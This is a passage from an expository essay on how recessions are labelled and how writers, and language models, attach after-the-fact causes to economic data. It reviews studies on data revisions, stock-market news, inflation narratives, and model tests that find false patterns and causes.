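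These steps number the states 1 and 2 without calling either one a recession. If an analyst swapped the numbers throughout, the model would fit the data equally well, a property that statisticians call label switching. Qin and Qu settle the numbering by requiring state 1 to have the lower average growth, and they multiply series such as unemployment by −1 so that low values are always bad. They call state 1 a recession only after doing this. They also fix the number of states in advance. An analyst who asked for three states could call the highest one a boom, but that name would also be the analyst's choice.

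An analyst needs evidence from outside the model to call a stretch of data a recession or a boom. Qin and Qu compare their results with the NBER dates. With GDP growth alone from 1972 to 2019, the model's results broadly matched those dates, but it essentially missed the recession of the early 2000s. When they gave a model of the same form 30 components of GDP instead, it found every NBER recession in the period. Their explanation is that adding the components mixes clear signals with noisy ones, while a model that uses them separately can give the noisy ones less weight. Their largest model, which uses 94 series on output, employment and hours worked, found all the NBER recessions between 1972 and 2024, with starting dates that matched the NBER's or came one to three quarters later.

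This agreement is good evidence that the label fits state 1, but the two sources are not fully independent because the committee also looks at output and employment. The researchers left out government spending because it does not rise and fall with the business cycle. The probabilities also benefit from hindsight. Michaillat recalls that two earlier regime-switching models did not signal the 2008 recession until January 2009, a year after it began and a month after the committee announced it.

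Michaillat's own method starts from the NBER's recession dates, so it relies on the NBER's classification of which periods were recessions. It uses unemployment and job vacancies, which statistical agencies barely revise. Michaillat smooths, rescales and combines the two series in different ways to construct 95,832 indicators, then looks for a threshold on each that separates recessions from other periods. For 1,028 of them, some range of thresholds detects all 15 US recessions between 1929 and 2025 without a false alarm. The estimated probability of a recession is zero when the indicator is below this range, rises steadily within it, and is 100% above it.

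With so many indicators, some could fit the past by luck. Michaillat therefore repeated the exercise from 1978 onwards, each time choosing an indicator from earlier data and testing it on the next episode. In all six recessions, the probability rose above zero before the committee's announcement, on average 5.2 months earlier. The method also gave a false signal of recession in 2023–24, when the labour market was weaker. Trained on data up to the end of 2025, it put the probability of a recession at 0% in August 2026.

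Michaillat found that none of the 4,356 indicators that use unemployment alone, including the one in Sahm's rule, could separate the 15 recessions from all other periods. A table of unemployment rates, like the invented one, can therefore meet a well-known recession rule without establishing that the period was a recession.

### Recessions that revisions remove

Even when everyone accepts the same rule, the label can change because the data are revised. Suppose GDP growth in four quarters is 0.4%, −0.1%, −0.1% and 0.3%. Under the two-quarter rule, the second and third quarters are a recession. A year later, the statistical agency uses better information to revise the third quarter to 0.0%. Output is only 0.1% higher than first reported, but the two quarters no longer count as a recession. The regime-switching model from the earlier example is less sensitive to the revision, with its probability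 for state 1 in the third quarter falling from 42% to 33%.

Britain and the United States have both had recessions of this kind under the two-quarter rule:

| Figures published | First quarter of the pair | Second quarter of the pair | Two falls in a row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, April 2012 | Q4 2011: −0.3% | Q1 2012: −0.2% | Yes |
| Britain, June 2013 | Q4 2011: −0.1% | Q1 2012: 0.0% | No |
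| US, July 2022 | Q1 2022: −1.6% | Q2 2022: −0.9% | Yes |
| US, September 2024 | Q1 2022: still a fall | Q2 2022: +0.3% | No |

The US figures are annual rates, which show how much GDP would change if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year. A 0.9% fall at an annual rate is a fall of only about 0.2% in the quarter itself, the same size as the British one.

The Register's *Official* (2012) reported the April 2012 figures from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) as the start of a double-dip recession, a second downturn soon after the first. The ONS had construction data only for January and February and had to assume a figure for March, according to Building's *Fall in construction sector output of 3% in first quarter 2012* (2012). A month later the ONS revised the quarter's GDP growth down slightly, to −0.3%, as Financial Planning Today's *UK GDP fell in the first quarter by more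 than estimated initially* reported. By the following year the estimated fall had shrunk to 0.083%, according to City A.M.'s *Did the UK's double-dip happen?*, and in June 2013 the ONS revised it to zero. *Rewriting history output growth since 2010* (2018), from the OBR, the UK's official budget forecaster, gives a later figure of +0.6%.

Building claimed in its headline that the fall in construction output "drags economy back into recession". Later data no longer show the recession that this causal claim was meant to explain. The early figures also influenced people who knew that revisions were likely. The OBR acknowledges that those figures made its December 2012 forecast more pessimistic.

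The June 2013 revision also shows how little the rule reflects a downturn's severity. International Business Times UK's *ONS* gives the next quarter's change as −0.5%. On those figures, output fell by about 0.6% over three quarters, but this did not count as a recession because the middle quarter was flat, while two consecutive quarterly falls of 0.1% would have counted.

The American figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which warned in *Gross Domestic Product, Second Quarter 2022 (Advance Estimate)* (2022) that its source data were incomplete. BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) changed the second fall to a rise of 0.3%. The NBER committee never declared a recession in 2022, so its record needed no correction. The 0.3% figure may change again, since BEA's *Information updates national economic accounts* (2026) lists every quarter from the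 start of 2021 as open to revision.

Whether a period counts as a recession can even change twice as GDP figures are revised. Michaillat quotes the economist James Hamilton as saying that the figures available in January 2002 gave no clear sign of a US recession in 2001, but that by the end of 2002 they showed falls in three successive quarters of 2001. The NBER committee now says the 2001 recession did not include two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, so it met the two-quarter rule in late 2002 but no longer does.

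The 2024 update turned a fall into a rise, or the reverse, in only one of the 20 quarters from 2019 to 2023, the second quarter of 2022. Growth in most quarters is too far from zero for a revision to do this. But people argue most about the two-quarter rule when growth is close to zero, and ONS (2025) reports that British revisions tend to be larger around turning points. For the 2010s, it found that estimates published three years later differed from the first ones by an average of 0.2 percentage points in either direction.

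That average is large compared with a fall of 0.1%. If revisions follow a bell curve centred on zero, a first estimate of −0.1% has roughly a one in three chance of being revised to zero or higher. For two such quarters, the chance that this happens to at least one is about 57% if the revisions are independent. Real revisions are not independent. The ONS raised its estimates for six quarters in a row from late 2011, for example. This brings the chance closer to one in three. Even so, a commentary that calls two falls of 0.1% a recession should give the date of the figures. This matters especially for a language model, which may have learned the first figures in training and then receive the revised ones in its prompt.

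### One series and the whole economy

The NBER definition requires a decline across the economy, so a fall in one series, however steep, cannot establish a recession on its own. If a country's largest shipyard closes, unemployment may rise sharply in the surrounding region while output and incomes grow everywhere else. Unemployment can also rise because more people start looking for work. The invented table has a single row of figures per segment, so it would look the same in all these cases.

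Unemployment also turns at different times from the rest of the economy. It had already risen from 4.4% in May 2007 to 5.0% in December 2007, the peak month after which the NBER recession began. After the trough in March 1991, it kept rising for 15 months. The same could be true in the invented table, where unemployment rises for eight quarters. If the economy had started to recover after the third, most of the segment that the commentary calls a recession would belong to an expansion.

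A writer can make the opposite mistake with quarters 21–32 by treating them as part of the recession because average unemployment is still higher than at the start. Recession and expansion refer to the direction of economic activity, which can grow for years before it regains its old level.

Relying on GDP alone to identify a recession is no safer. In the second quarter of 2022, GDP was falling according to the figures available then, but BEA's *GDP and the Economy* (2022) described the quarter as a period of low unemployment. A model given only the GDP column could have reported a recession, even though the unemployment column gave no reason to report one.

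### "Because of the recession"

Even if better data confirm the recession, the sentence "Unemployment jumped because of the recession" may explain very little, depending on how "recession" is defined. Under Sahm's rule it is circular, because the only test is whether unemployment has risen by at least half a percentage point. Under the NBER definition it is partly circular, because falling employment is among the things the committee looks for. Under the two-quarter rule it is a real causal claim, that falling output led firms to cut jobs. That is plausible, but the writer needs GDP figures to support it, and the reader still doesn't know why output fell.

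The phrase can serve as useful shorthand for saying that the rise in unemployment was part of a general decline and did not come from job losses at one shipyard or an influx of jobseekers. But a writer can state how far the decline spread directly by writing, "Unemployment rose by 2.1 points while output, incomes and sales fell." Readers can then see which other series they would have to check.

In the equation for the invented table, U = a + bP + cZ + e, the tax reform and the export slump each have a term. A writer who added the recession as a third cause would count the same effects twice, because "recession" is largely a name for what the reform, the slump and other influences did to the economy together. A recession works better as an explanation for smaller events. "The shipyard closed because of the recession" is not circular, since a single shipyard has little influence on whether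 the country is in recession. This causal claim still needs evidence that the yard lost orders because demand fell and not, for instance, because a foreign competitor was cheaper.

In its account of the second quarter of 2022, BEA reports that GDP fell "amid" inflation, supply-chain problems and rising interest rates, without calling the decline a recession or saying what caused it. BEA adds that it cannot quantify the effects of these conditions because the source data do not show them separately.

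## Explanations after the event in human writing and in training data

Many writers are less careful than BEA about naming causes. A well-known example from hydrology involves the yearly flow of the Nile at Aswan from 1871 to 1970, which fell sharply near the end of the 19th century. Statisticians often use this record to test methods for finding breaks in data.

Betken (2016), in *Change point estimation based on Wilcoxon tests*, lists estimates that put the break in 1898 or 1899, and calls the construction of the Aswan Low Dam between 1898 and 1902 a popular explanation. The statistician Cobb instead cited rainfall records, which suggest that tropical rainfall declined at about that time. Bhaduri, Roy and Pal (2020), in *Rough-Fuzzy CPD*, associate the 1898 break with the Fashoda incident, a standoff that year between British and French forces on the upper Nile. Their own algorithm, designed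 for gradual changes, put the break in 1902. They point out that two barrages (low dams with gates), at Zifta and Assiut, were completed that year.

| Proposed explanation | Date | Could it have lowered the yearly flow at Aswan? |
|---|---|---|
| Aswan Low Dam | 1898–1902 | Not in 1898 or 1899, when construction had barely begun |
| Fashoda incident | 1898 | No obvious way |
| Zifta and Assiut barrages | 1902 | No, both are downstream of Aswan |
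| Less rain in the tropics | Around 1898 | Yes, directly |

All four explanations match an estimated date of the break, so the dates don't show which is right. Cobb's has the best support because it rests on a second set of measurements. If the dam had caused the fall, rain gauges far upstream would have shown no change. Even so, the dam remains a popular explanation, and one benchmark for AI explanations lists it as the correct answer.

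Bhaduri and colleagues were testing an algorithm and mention these events only in passing, but their paper shows how easy it is to find an event to explain a date already estimated. When the estimate moved by four years, there was a different event to match it. In data on British road casualties, they found breaks in 1975 and 1983 and describe both as close to the true ones, but the event they give for the first, a campaign for seat-belt laws, began in 1972. Three of the five breaks they found in India's COVID-19 data for 2020 were close to the start of a lockdown or reopening phase, and they infer that these three measures had stronger effects than other nationwide ones. But India went through at least six such phases between late March and early August, so some of the matches could be due to chance alone.

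### News and stock prices

Newspapers explain the stock market every trading day, so researchers can compare a long record of explanations with what happened. In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) estimated how much of the movement in US stock prices news could explain. They took monthly data from 1926 to 1985 on seven measures, including dividends, industrial production, interest rates and inflation, and predicted each one from past values. They treated the difference between the predicted and actual figures as that month's economic news, which explained about a fifth of the variation in stock returns. In a looser test, they also included figures for the following two months, because investors may learn of changes before the statistics show them. This raised the explained variation to between 29% and 39%.

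To see whether political and world events explained the rest, Cutler and colleagues chose 49 from an almanac, keeping only those that were the lead story in the New York Times and that its business section described as affecting investors. The market fell by 6.62% on the Monday after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, and by 4.37% on the Monday after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But overall the responses were fairly small, even though this selection favoured events with large ones. They also took the largest price moves of the previous fifty years and checked the news reports of the time. Many of the largest recent moves happened on days without major news.

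A later paper, *What Moves Stock Prices: Another Look*, repeated the exercise for 1988 to 2012, according to the investment blog Novel Investor. CBS News' *What moves stock prices?* quotes its conclusion that linking large moves to economic news had become "if anything, more difficult". The author found it hard to see how one day's news could justify changing the value of the whole US market by 5 to 10 percent.

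Part of the problem may be that researchers measured news too crudely. Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2013), in *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, used text analysis to identify relevant news about companies. If such news matters, a company's shares should follow the general market less closely on days when it appears. Earlier research had found no such difference, but with the better measure, the general market explained 16% of a share's movement on days with identified news and 33% on other days. After extreme moves, prices tended to continue in the same direction if there had been identified news and to reverse if there had been none. So some price moves reflect news, but a story written about a move that soon reverses may explain very little.

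Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, studied the explanations in next-day newspaper reports on 8,049 large daily moves in 19 national stock markets. The US sample includes all 1,179 days from 1900 to 2023 on which the market rose or fell by at least 2.5%. More than 45 trained readers sorted the reports into 17 categories by the explanation given, including one for reports that gave none, and rated how confident each journalist seemed.

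The newspapers gave no identifiable reason for 17% of the US jumps. Over the past 90 years, this share has fallen from about 35% to 10%. Baker and colleagues suggest that it fell because companies now disclose more, economic statistics are better and financial reporting is more professional. Journalists may also have become more willing to name a cause, which the decline alone can't rule out. Baker and colleagues leave open whether the size of the moves now reflects the news any better, which is what Cutler and colleagues asked. A journalist can correctly identify the news that started a fall without being able to explain why the fall was as large as 5%.

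Since 1980, newspapers have attributed 47% of upward US jumps to policy, compared with 22% of downward ones. This gap could mean that journalists credit policymakers with good days and overlook their mistakes. Baker and colleagues can't exclude some bias, but they found the explanations consistent with the dates of central bank announcements, statistical releases and elections, and with which industries' shares moved most. Markets were also calmer after jumps attributed to monetary policy than after other jumps, which would be unlikely if journalists chose their reasons at random.

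In the clearest cases, the evidence is far more detailed than a quarterly table. Baker and colleagues plot one day minute by minute, and the market jumps by more than 3% after a surprise interest rate cut. If one important announcement arrived at a random moment in each six-and-a-half-hour trading day, the chance of it falling within the five minutes before an unrelated jump would be about 1.3%, compared with 98% for finding an event within six months of a break in the unemployment data.

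Most market commentary is about much smaller moves. In a small random sample of days without a jump, 57% of newspaper reports gave a reason for the previous day's move and 43% gave none. Jumps occur on only 3.5% of US trading days. If a newspaper prints one market report a day, 1,000 reports will include about 29 that explain a jump and about 550 that explain an ordinary day. Training a language model on those reports would give it roughly 19 explanations of ordinary moves for each explanation of a jump.

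### What people say about inflation

*Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* describes a study by Andre and co-authors (2024), who asked thousands of US households to explain in their own words why inflation had risen. Experts mostly blamed high demand, which they traced to government spending and loose monetary policy. Households and company managers gave more varied answers, and often pointed to supply problems or political mismanagement. Inflation can have several causes, so each group may have been partly right, but the published inflation rate is consistent with all of these explanations.

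Schmidt used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to search German media from 2022 for the inflation narratives that Andre and co-authors had identified, and found them there too.

Measuring such stories is partly a matter of judgment. Three trained experts who marked causal narratives in newspaper articles about inflation reached notably different results despite detailed written rules. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, warns that researchers who sort open-ended answers by hand can choose categories that suit them, even unconsciously. Using a language model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* reports that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, found narratives in most of the texts it received, even when there were none.

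### Why a story fitted to the data is persuasive

Economists have proposed two explanations for the appeal of causal stories. The first, by Eliaz and Spiegler (2020), treats a narrative as a simplified diagram with arrows from causes to effects. People fit the diagram to real data, but it can mislead them if it leaves out a variable or has an arrow pointing the wrong way.

Suppose that exports slump in half of all years and that a slump raises unemployment from 5.0% to 7.1%. Governments reform taxes in 80% of slump years and 20% of other years, and the reforms have no effect on unemployment. Average unemployment is 5.0 + 0.8 × 2.1 = 6.68% in years with a reform and 5.0 + 0.2 × 2.1 = 5.42% in years without one. Someone whose diagram has only one arrow, from reform to unemployment, would conclude that reforms raise unemployment by 1.26 percentage points.

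That person would also expect unemployment to average 5.42% if governments stopped reforming taxes. In fact it would stay at 6.05%, the average over all years. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, each narrative comes with a policy, and people adopt the pair that lets them look forward to the best outcome. The false story has the advantage here because only it offers a way to reduce unemployment. In a 2024 extension, Eliaz and Spiegler argue that media companies attract audiences by supplying biased information together with stories that make people feel they can change things.

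The second explanation concerns timing. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), Schwartzstein and Sunderam imagine a persuader who proposes an explanation after everyone has seen the data. The audience accepts it if it makes the data more probable than their own explanation does. They don't adjust for the persuader having seen the data before proposing it.

The twelve coin tosses in the earlier unemployment example show why this is a mistake. The rate rose in each of quarters 4–7 and fell in each of quarters 8–10. A commentator says that weak demand pushed unemployment up in the first period and a hiring drive brought it down in the second. Suppose this story gives the rate a 90% chance of moving in the stated direction in each of those seven quarters, and a 50% chance of rising in each of the other five. The story then makes the observed sequence about 61 times as probable as a fair coin does,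 because (0.9/0.5)^7 ≈ 61, so by that standard it beats the true explanation, which is chance.

But if the coin had landed differently, the commentator would have told a different story. There are 2^7 = 128 possible sequences of rises and falls over those seven quarters. Someone who gave equal weight in advance to 128 stories, one for each sequence, would assign the observed sequence a probability of 1/128, the same as a fair coin does. The advantage of 61 to 1 comes entirely from choosing the story afterwards.

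Experiments confirm that causal stories can change what people believe. Andre and co-authors randomly varied which inflation narratives people had in mind, and found that exposure to narratives from the media shifted their beliefs. Because of the random assignment, earlier differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the shift. The result doesn't show whether the narratives persuaded people because they fitted the data, as in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, or because they offered hope.

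The effect probably also depends on circumstances, since Schmidt and co-authors (2023) found in German data that the intensity of inflation narratives in the media affected expectations only when inflation was high. However, Lamla and Lein (2014) found that households forecast inflation more accurately when the media reported on it intensively. They also found that negative or sensational reporting could make inflation seem higher than it was.

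### Explanations that models write for other models

Training text usually includes news, so language models learn partly from human explanations like these. Researchers also use language models to write explanations in bulk and then train other systems on them. Ram and colleagues, for example, prompt a model for two or three plausible drivers at every data point.

With that prompt, the model would give between 64 and 96 drivers for the 32 quarters of the invented series. Each driver must suit its date, which encourages the model to use recalled history. The prompt also forbids repetitive explanations. If one slow-moving cause kept unemployment high for two years, this rule would push the model to give a new reason each quarter.

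The model also writes with hindsight, because it sees later values in the series while it annotates earlier ones. Ram and colleagues tested what this adds by training simple classifiers to predict from the text alone whether the series would rise or fall:

| Text used for the prediction | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Real news, two collections | 53.3% and 54.4% |
| Model-written text, with later values visible | 55.5% |
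| Model-written text, without later values | 49.1% |

When the model wrote the text without seeing the later values, the text predicted direction about as well as a coin toss. Ram and colleagues take this as a reason to show the model those values, since real news contains some information about what comes next. But it also means that a fluent list of drivers written only from past figures may contain almost no evidence about where the series is heading.

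The training doesn't require the stated causes to be real. Ram and colleagues give the example of a text stating that, because of tariffs, oil prices should peak in the next two days. The forecast uses the timing of the peak, so the text would be just as helpful if the real cause were a refinery fire. They also trained a small language model to forecast, and its average error was 1.172 without text, 1.140 with real news and 1.087 with model-written text. The real news came from a single stock-market dataset, which helps to explain why it did less well on other subjects. The lower error with model-written text gives researchers who want better forecasts a good reason to produce more invented explanations.

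The model reads the explanations and must answer only with numbers, so this training teaches it to rely on explanations but doesn't directly teach it to write commentary. In a test with 1,000 artificial series, the full forecasting system had an error of 2.802 when the text described the future trend correctly and 3.025 when it described the opposite trend. A comparable system without text had an error of 2.929.

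The prompt that asks for imagined events comes from Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a series of numbers with a hint about the subject, and asked for a "natural-sounding explanation" without any figures. They compared these imagined events with other texts about the same future values, such as the exact size of the next change or a plain description of the trend. Forecasts became less accurate as the texts became less explicit. The imagined events were the least explicit of the texts based on future values, and were less useful for forecasting than a plain statement that the series would fall.

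### Captions with information that the chart lacks

Human-written training text can teach a model to make claims that go beyond its evidence, even when every statement in the text is true. An economist who captions a chart "Unemployment rose after the banking crisis" may have spent ten pages discussing that crisis, so the caption is well supported for anyone who reads the report. But if a developer trains a model on the chart and caption alone, the model has to learn to mention the crisis based only on the unemployment line.

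Lim, Ahn and Kim (2025) argue in *ChartCap* that asking a model to predict information absent from the chart is a cause of hallucination, the tendency of models to generate false or unsupported statements. They argue that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the input doesn't contain enough information to solve it. The best a model can do is learn which statements usually accompany similar charts. If 60% of the captions for charts with a bump in unemployment mention a recession and 5% say that the reason is unclear, a model that has learned these frequencies will mention a recession twelve times as often as it writes that the reason is unclear.

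Lim and colleagues compared their dataset with ten earlier ones. Four of the ten consist entirely of real-world charts, and all four include captions with information that readers can't find in the chart. The largest has 3.9 million image-caption pairs, though some of its images are diagrams. Two of the others draw on websites such as Statista and Pew, which publish economic and social statistics.

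To build a cleaner collection, Lim and colleagues started with 3.1 million images, removed diagrams and other unsuitable ones, and had language models write new captions using only what was visible. The models recorded missing details, such as a title, as "not specified", so that other models trained on the captions would learn not to fill in missing details. In a manual check of 100 charts, the step that extracted the main facts was 94% accurate. The finished dataset contains 565,000 charts with captions, and people verified the 56,000 that serve as test data.

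Models that Lim and colleagues trained on this dataset wrote more accurate captions with fewer hallucinations. Human judges also preferred these captions to ones people had written for two earlier datasets. This is the best evidence here that the content of training text affects how often a model goes beyond its data. However, the new captions were also more detailed and followed a fixed outline for each type of chart, so removing outside information may not explain all of the improvement. Much of that information was also not about causes. In the example Lim and colleagues print, the original caption mentions missing error bars and physical parameters that don't appear in the chart.

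The newspaper studies, surveys and prompts show that explanations after the event are common in the kinds of text that models learn from, but they don't show how many of a model's unsupported causal claims come from that text. Some could come from human raters who prefer confident answers, or from prompts in which users ask for a cause. Researchers could test the effect of the text directly by training two copies of a model on the same market reports, with the causal sentences removed for one copy, and then asking both to comment on the same summary table.

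## Experiments on false patterns, false causes and the wording of the request

Researchers can also test a finished model with data that contain no real pattern, break or cause. The right answer in such a null test is to report none. These and related experiments have used number puzzles, medical records, workplace coincidences and school questions. None involved commentary on a table of economic figures, so any conclusions about that task are inferences.

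### Patterns in random numbers

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, showed five models the first five numbers of each of 724 number series and asked them to explain each series in one sentence. "Idola tribus" is Francis Bacon's term for the human tendency to suppose more order in the world than there is. Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding 8 each time, and others followed a rule except for one number that was off by 1. The remaining 200 were random, though in half of these each number was larger than the last.

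All five models explained every series that grew by a fixed amount. They did much worse on the 100 series with no constraint at all:

| Model | Acceptable answers | Answers of "random" | Acceptable answers, new prompt | Answers of "random", new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 5% | 83% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 28% | 94% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 14% | 97% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 17% | 30% | 30% |
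| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 0% | 86% | 86% |

In a typical failure, o3 received the numbers 54, 74, 24, 5, 23 and wrote that each number comes from reversing the digits of the previous one, then alternately adding and subtracting 29. This works for the first step (45 + 29 = 74), but the second step gives 47 − 29 = 18 instead of 24. In other answers, o3 and o4-mini tried explanations based on atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone country codes.

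An answer counted as acceptable if it called the series random or gave a rule that didn't contradict the five numbers. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 described two interleaved series, one falling by 27 each time and the other rising by 24. The rule fits, but the pattern is false because a random number generator produced the series. Some rule always fits, since a fourth-degree curve can pass through any five points. The share of answers that called the series random is therefore the better guide for economic commentary, where an explanation can match all the past figures and still be wrong. That share averaged only 12.8% on the original prompt.

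That prompt began, "Please explain the regularity in the following number series", which presupposes that there is one. A student given this question in an exam would also look for a rule. Ishikawa and colleagues therefore tried a new prompt, which added that the model could call the series random if it found no significant regularity. The average share of "random" answers rose to 75.8%, but Gemini gave about as many acceptable answers as before.

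The new prompt also made some models miss real patterns. The series 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 would have gaps of 3, 4, 5 and 6 if its second number were 7. Of 100 such series, o4-mini called 59 random and o3 called 33 random. Ishikawa and colleagues accept these answers because the series have no exact rule. Applying the same standard to a table of unemployment rates would mean dismissing a clear upward trend because of one odd quarter.

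The random series that only increase are closer to economic data, since prices and output often rise for years. The models called these series random 36.4% of the time on average under the new prompt. A better answer would be that the numbers rise by irregular steps, which describes the trend without inventing a rule for it.

A model judge, o3, scored all 3,620 answers. In a trial on 21 descriptions, a small sample, its verdict on whether a description was acceptable differed from the researchers' only once. It also rejected 48 of its own 100 explanations of the fully random series, which Ishikawa and colleagues take as a sign that it asserts patterns it can recognise as wrong. However, the judging prompt included how each series had been generated, which o3 did not have when it wrote the explanations. Even so, it already had the five numbers and needed only simple arithmetic to check a rule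 against them.

"Explain what drove unemployment in quarters 13–20" presupposes a cause in the same way. Most models would probably do better if told that they may answer that the table shows no cause. A developer who adds this instruction should also test the prompt on tables that do contain good evidence, in case the model starts to dismiss that evidence too.

### Causes that make no difference

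Suppose 40 of 100 patients who take a pill recover, and so do 40 of 100 who don't, so there is no reason to think the pill works. In the contingency-judgment task, psychologists show people a series of patients with results like these and ask them to rate how effective the treatment was. People often rate it well above zero, an error known as the illusion of causality.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave the task to three models from 2024, using 1,000 generated lists of 20 to 100 patients in which recovery was equally likely with and without the treatment. The models had to rate the treatment from 0 (non-effective) to 100 (totally effective).

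In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024), Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues also gave these models a writing task. The models had to write a news headline for each of 1,000 research abstracts about absurd correlations, first as a journalist and then as a researcher. Expert readers classified the headlines by the claims they made.

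| Model | Average rating of useless treatments | Ratings of 0 | Causal headlines, as journalist | Causal headlines, as researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% | 28.9% | 30.9% |

The form of the question probably inflated the ratings. The models had to reply with only a number, so they had no room to count the patients in each group. The prompt defined 50 as "quite effective", so a model that chose the middle of the scale to express uncertainty would appear to rate the treatment as effective. Both Claude and Gemini had a median rating of 50. The scale also has no values below zero, so every random error counts as an illusion.

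Some models may have looked only at the treated patients. In one case from the 2025 paper, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did three of the six who did not. A model that reported the recovery rate of the treated patients would answer 50. This is a serious mistake, like judging a policy without a control series, but a developer could address it by asking the model for both recovery rates first. Six untreated patients are also too few to show that the medicine has no effect, and no answer on the scale meant "the data cannot show this".

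Outside knowledge does not explain the high ratings. It could justify a high rating for real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, but the models rated invented and unnamed treatments slightly higher. Carro and colleagues had no human participants for comparison. They also report identical averages and spreads for two different settings of the models' randomness, which is probably a copying error.

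The headlines are closer to economic commentary because the models wrote sentences. One headline, "Is Your Name Niko? It Might Be Affecting Mastercard's Stock Prices!", counted as causal despite the word "might". Most headlines reported only a correlation. For comparison, Carro and colleagues cite a study in which 22% of press releases written by people exaggerated a correlation into a cause, but the comparison is rough because those press releases described real research. Causal sentences could be more common in economic commentary, because it is more plausible that a stimulus lowers unemployment than that a first name moves a share price.

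Warnings in the source text had mixed effects. When abstracts stated that correlation does not imply causation, Claude, writing as a journalist, produced purely correlational headlines for 85.7% of them, compared with 71.7% for abstracts that used causal language. GPT-4o-Mini wrote slightly more causal headlines when the abstract contained the warning than when it contained causal language. A model could similarly drop a caveat under a summary table when it turns the table into prose.

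### Events that happen close together

The earlier of the two papers also tested timing. The models read, for example, that breaking a mirror is said to bring bad luck, along with accounts from believers, including one in which the bad luck came before the mirror broke. The models estimated how likely bad luck was after breaking a mirror, and their averages ranged from 14 out of 100 for Gemini to 57 for GPT-4o-Mini. But bad luck can follow a broken mirror by chance, so an estimate above zero is not necessarily a causal claim.

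Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, asked more directly about links between events. They recruited 100 people for each of three tasks and collected 100 answers from each of nine models. One task contained two short stories:

- An employee is up for promotion. The day before the meeting, emails between the boss and a coworker increase sharply, and the employee is then turned down.
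- The families of the owners of three construction firms stay at the same bed and breakfast. All three firms later raise their prices, and an investor in one of them makes a large profit.

People and models rated how far the coworker or the visits might be connected to the outcome, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 4 ("uncertain") to 7 ("a great deal"). People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37. The models' average ratings ranged from 4.14, for a small DeepSeek model, to 6.46, for Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the test, averaged 6.24.

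Mai and colleagues treat 4 as the correct answer and anything higher as a sign of an illusory pattern. That is debatable, because price-fixing is a reasonable suspicion when three competitors' families meet and all three firms then raise prices. "Connected" is also a weaker word than "caused". The comparison with people is more convincing, because people who read the same stories were about a point less sure.

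The models do respond to evidence when the stories are changed. Mai and colleagues tested four of the models on a version in which the promotion and pricing decisions came before the suspicious events, and on another with direct proof, such as records that the coworker had influenced the committee. Average ratings were about 2.6 when the order of events ruled out the link and between 6.6 and 7.0 when there was proof. GPT-5.2 gave 2.55 and 6.98 for these versions, so its 6.24 for the ambiguous stories was much closer to its rating for a proven link than to its rating for one that was ruled out. People did not rate these versions, so it isn't clear whether they would have rated the ambiguous and proven cases further apart than the models did.

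When three smaller models explained their ratings, closeness in time made up 24% to 33% of the reasoning patterns that the researchers identified. A tax reform in the same quarter as a rise in unemployment provides this cue. If the results carry over, a model given the reform's date with the table will often treat the timing as strong evidence that the reform caused the rise, although one can nearly always find some event near a break in the data.

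### The amount of text and the similarity of its meaning

In another task from Mai and colleagues, participants read 24 statements about a larger company, 16 of them positive, and 12 about a smaller one, 8 of them positive. They then chose which company's shares to buy. Two thirds of the statements about each company were positive, so Mai and colleagues expect an unbiased investor to choose the smaller company half the time. People chose it 40% of the time and the models 31%.

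Choosing the larger company is probably not an error, because more statements give a more reliable estimate. If an investor starts by considering every proportion of good news equally likely, the standard calculation adds one good and one bad statement to each company's count. The estimated share of good news is then 17/26, or 65.4%, for the larger company and 9/14, or 64.3%, for the smaller one. The estimate for the larger company is also less uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points compared with 12. An investor who dislikes risk therefore has a reason to prefer the larger company, and even one who is indifferent to risk has no reason to avoid it.

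The 50% standard also assumes that investors break ties at random. A model that always settled ties in favour of the better-documented company would never choose the smaller one, even if it considered them equally good. A hundred people are likely to settle ties in different ways, which brings their average closer to 50%. The models' more extreme result may therefore reflect consistent tie-breaking rather than a stronger illusion.

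Mai and colleagues also ran a test in which the larger company had the worse record, with 14 positive statements out of 22 compared with eight out of 12 for the smaller one. Three of the four models tested still chose the larger company more often than not. But by the same calculation the smaller company leads by less than two points, so choosing the larger one costs the investor almost nothing. The lead is also much smaller than the uncertainty of each estimate, which is about 10 points or more.

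The amount of text is a worse guide to the causes of economic events. If a search returns ten articles about the tax reform and three about exports, that may only mean that newspapers find tax more interesting. To test whether models judge causes by the number of articles, a researcher could give them ten copies of the same report on the reform. The investment task doesn't show whether they do, because its extra statements contained extra information.

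A model may also rely on similarity of meaning instead of evidence. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) collected 3,008 school questions that pair an assertion with a reason. In 1,895 of them both statements are true, but in 718 of these the reason doesn't explain the assertion. One such pair states that the cerebellum coordinates movement and that the medulla controls coughing and sneezing, but neither fact explains the other. The researchers asked 21 openly available models whether the reason explained the assertion.

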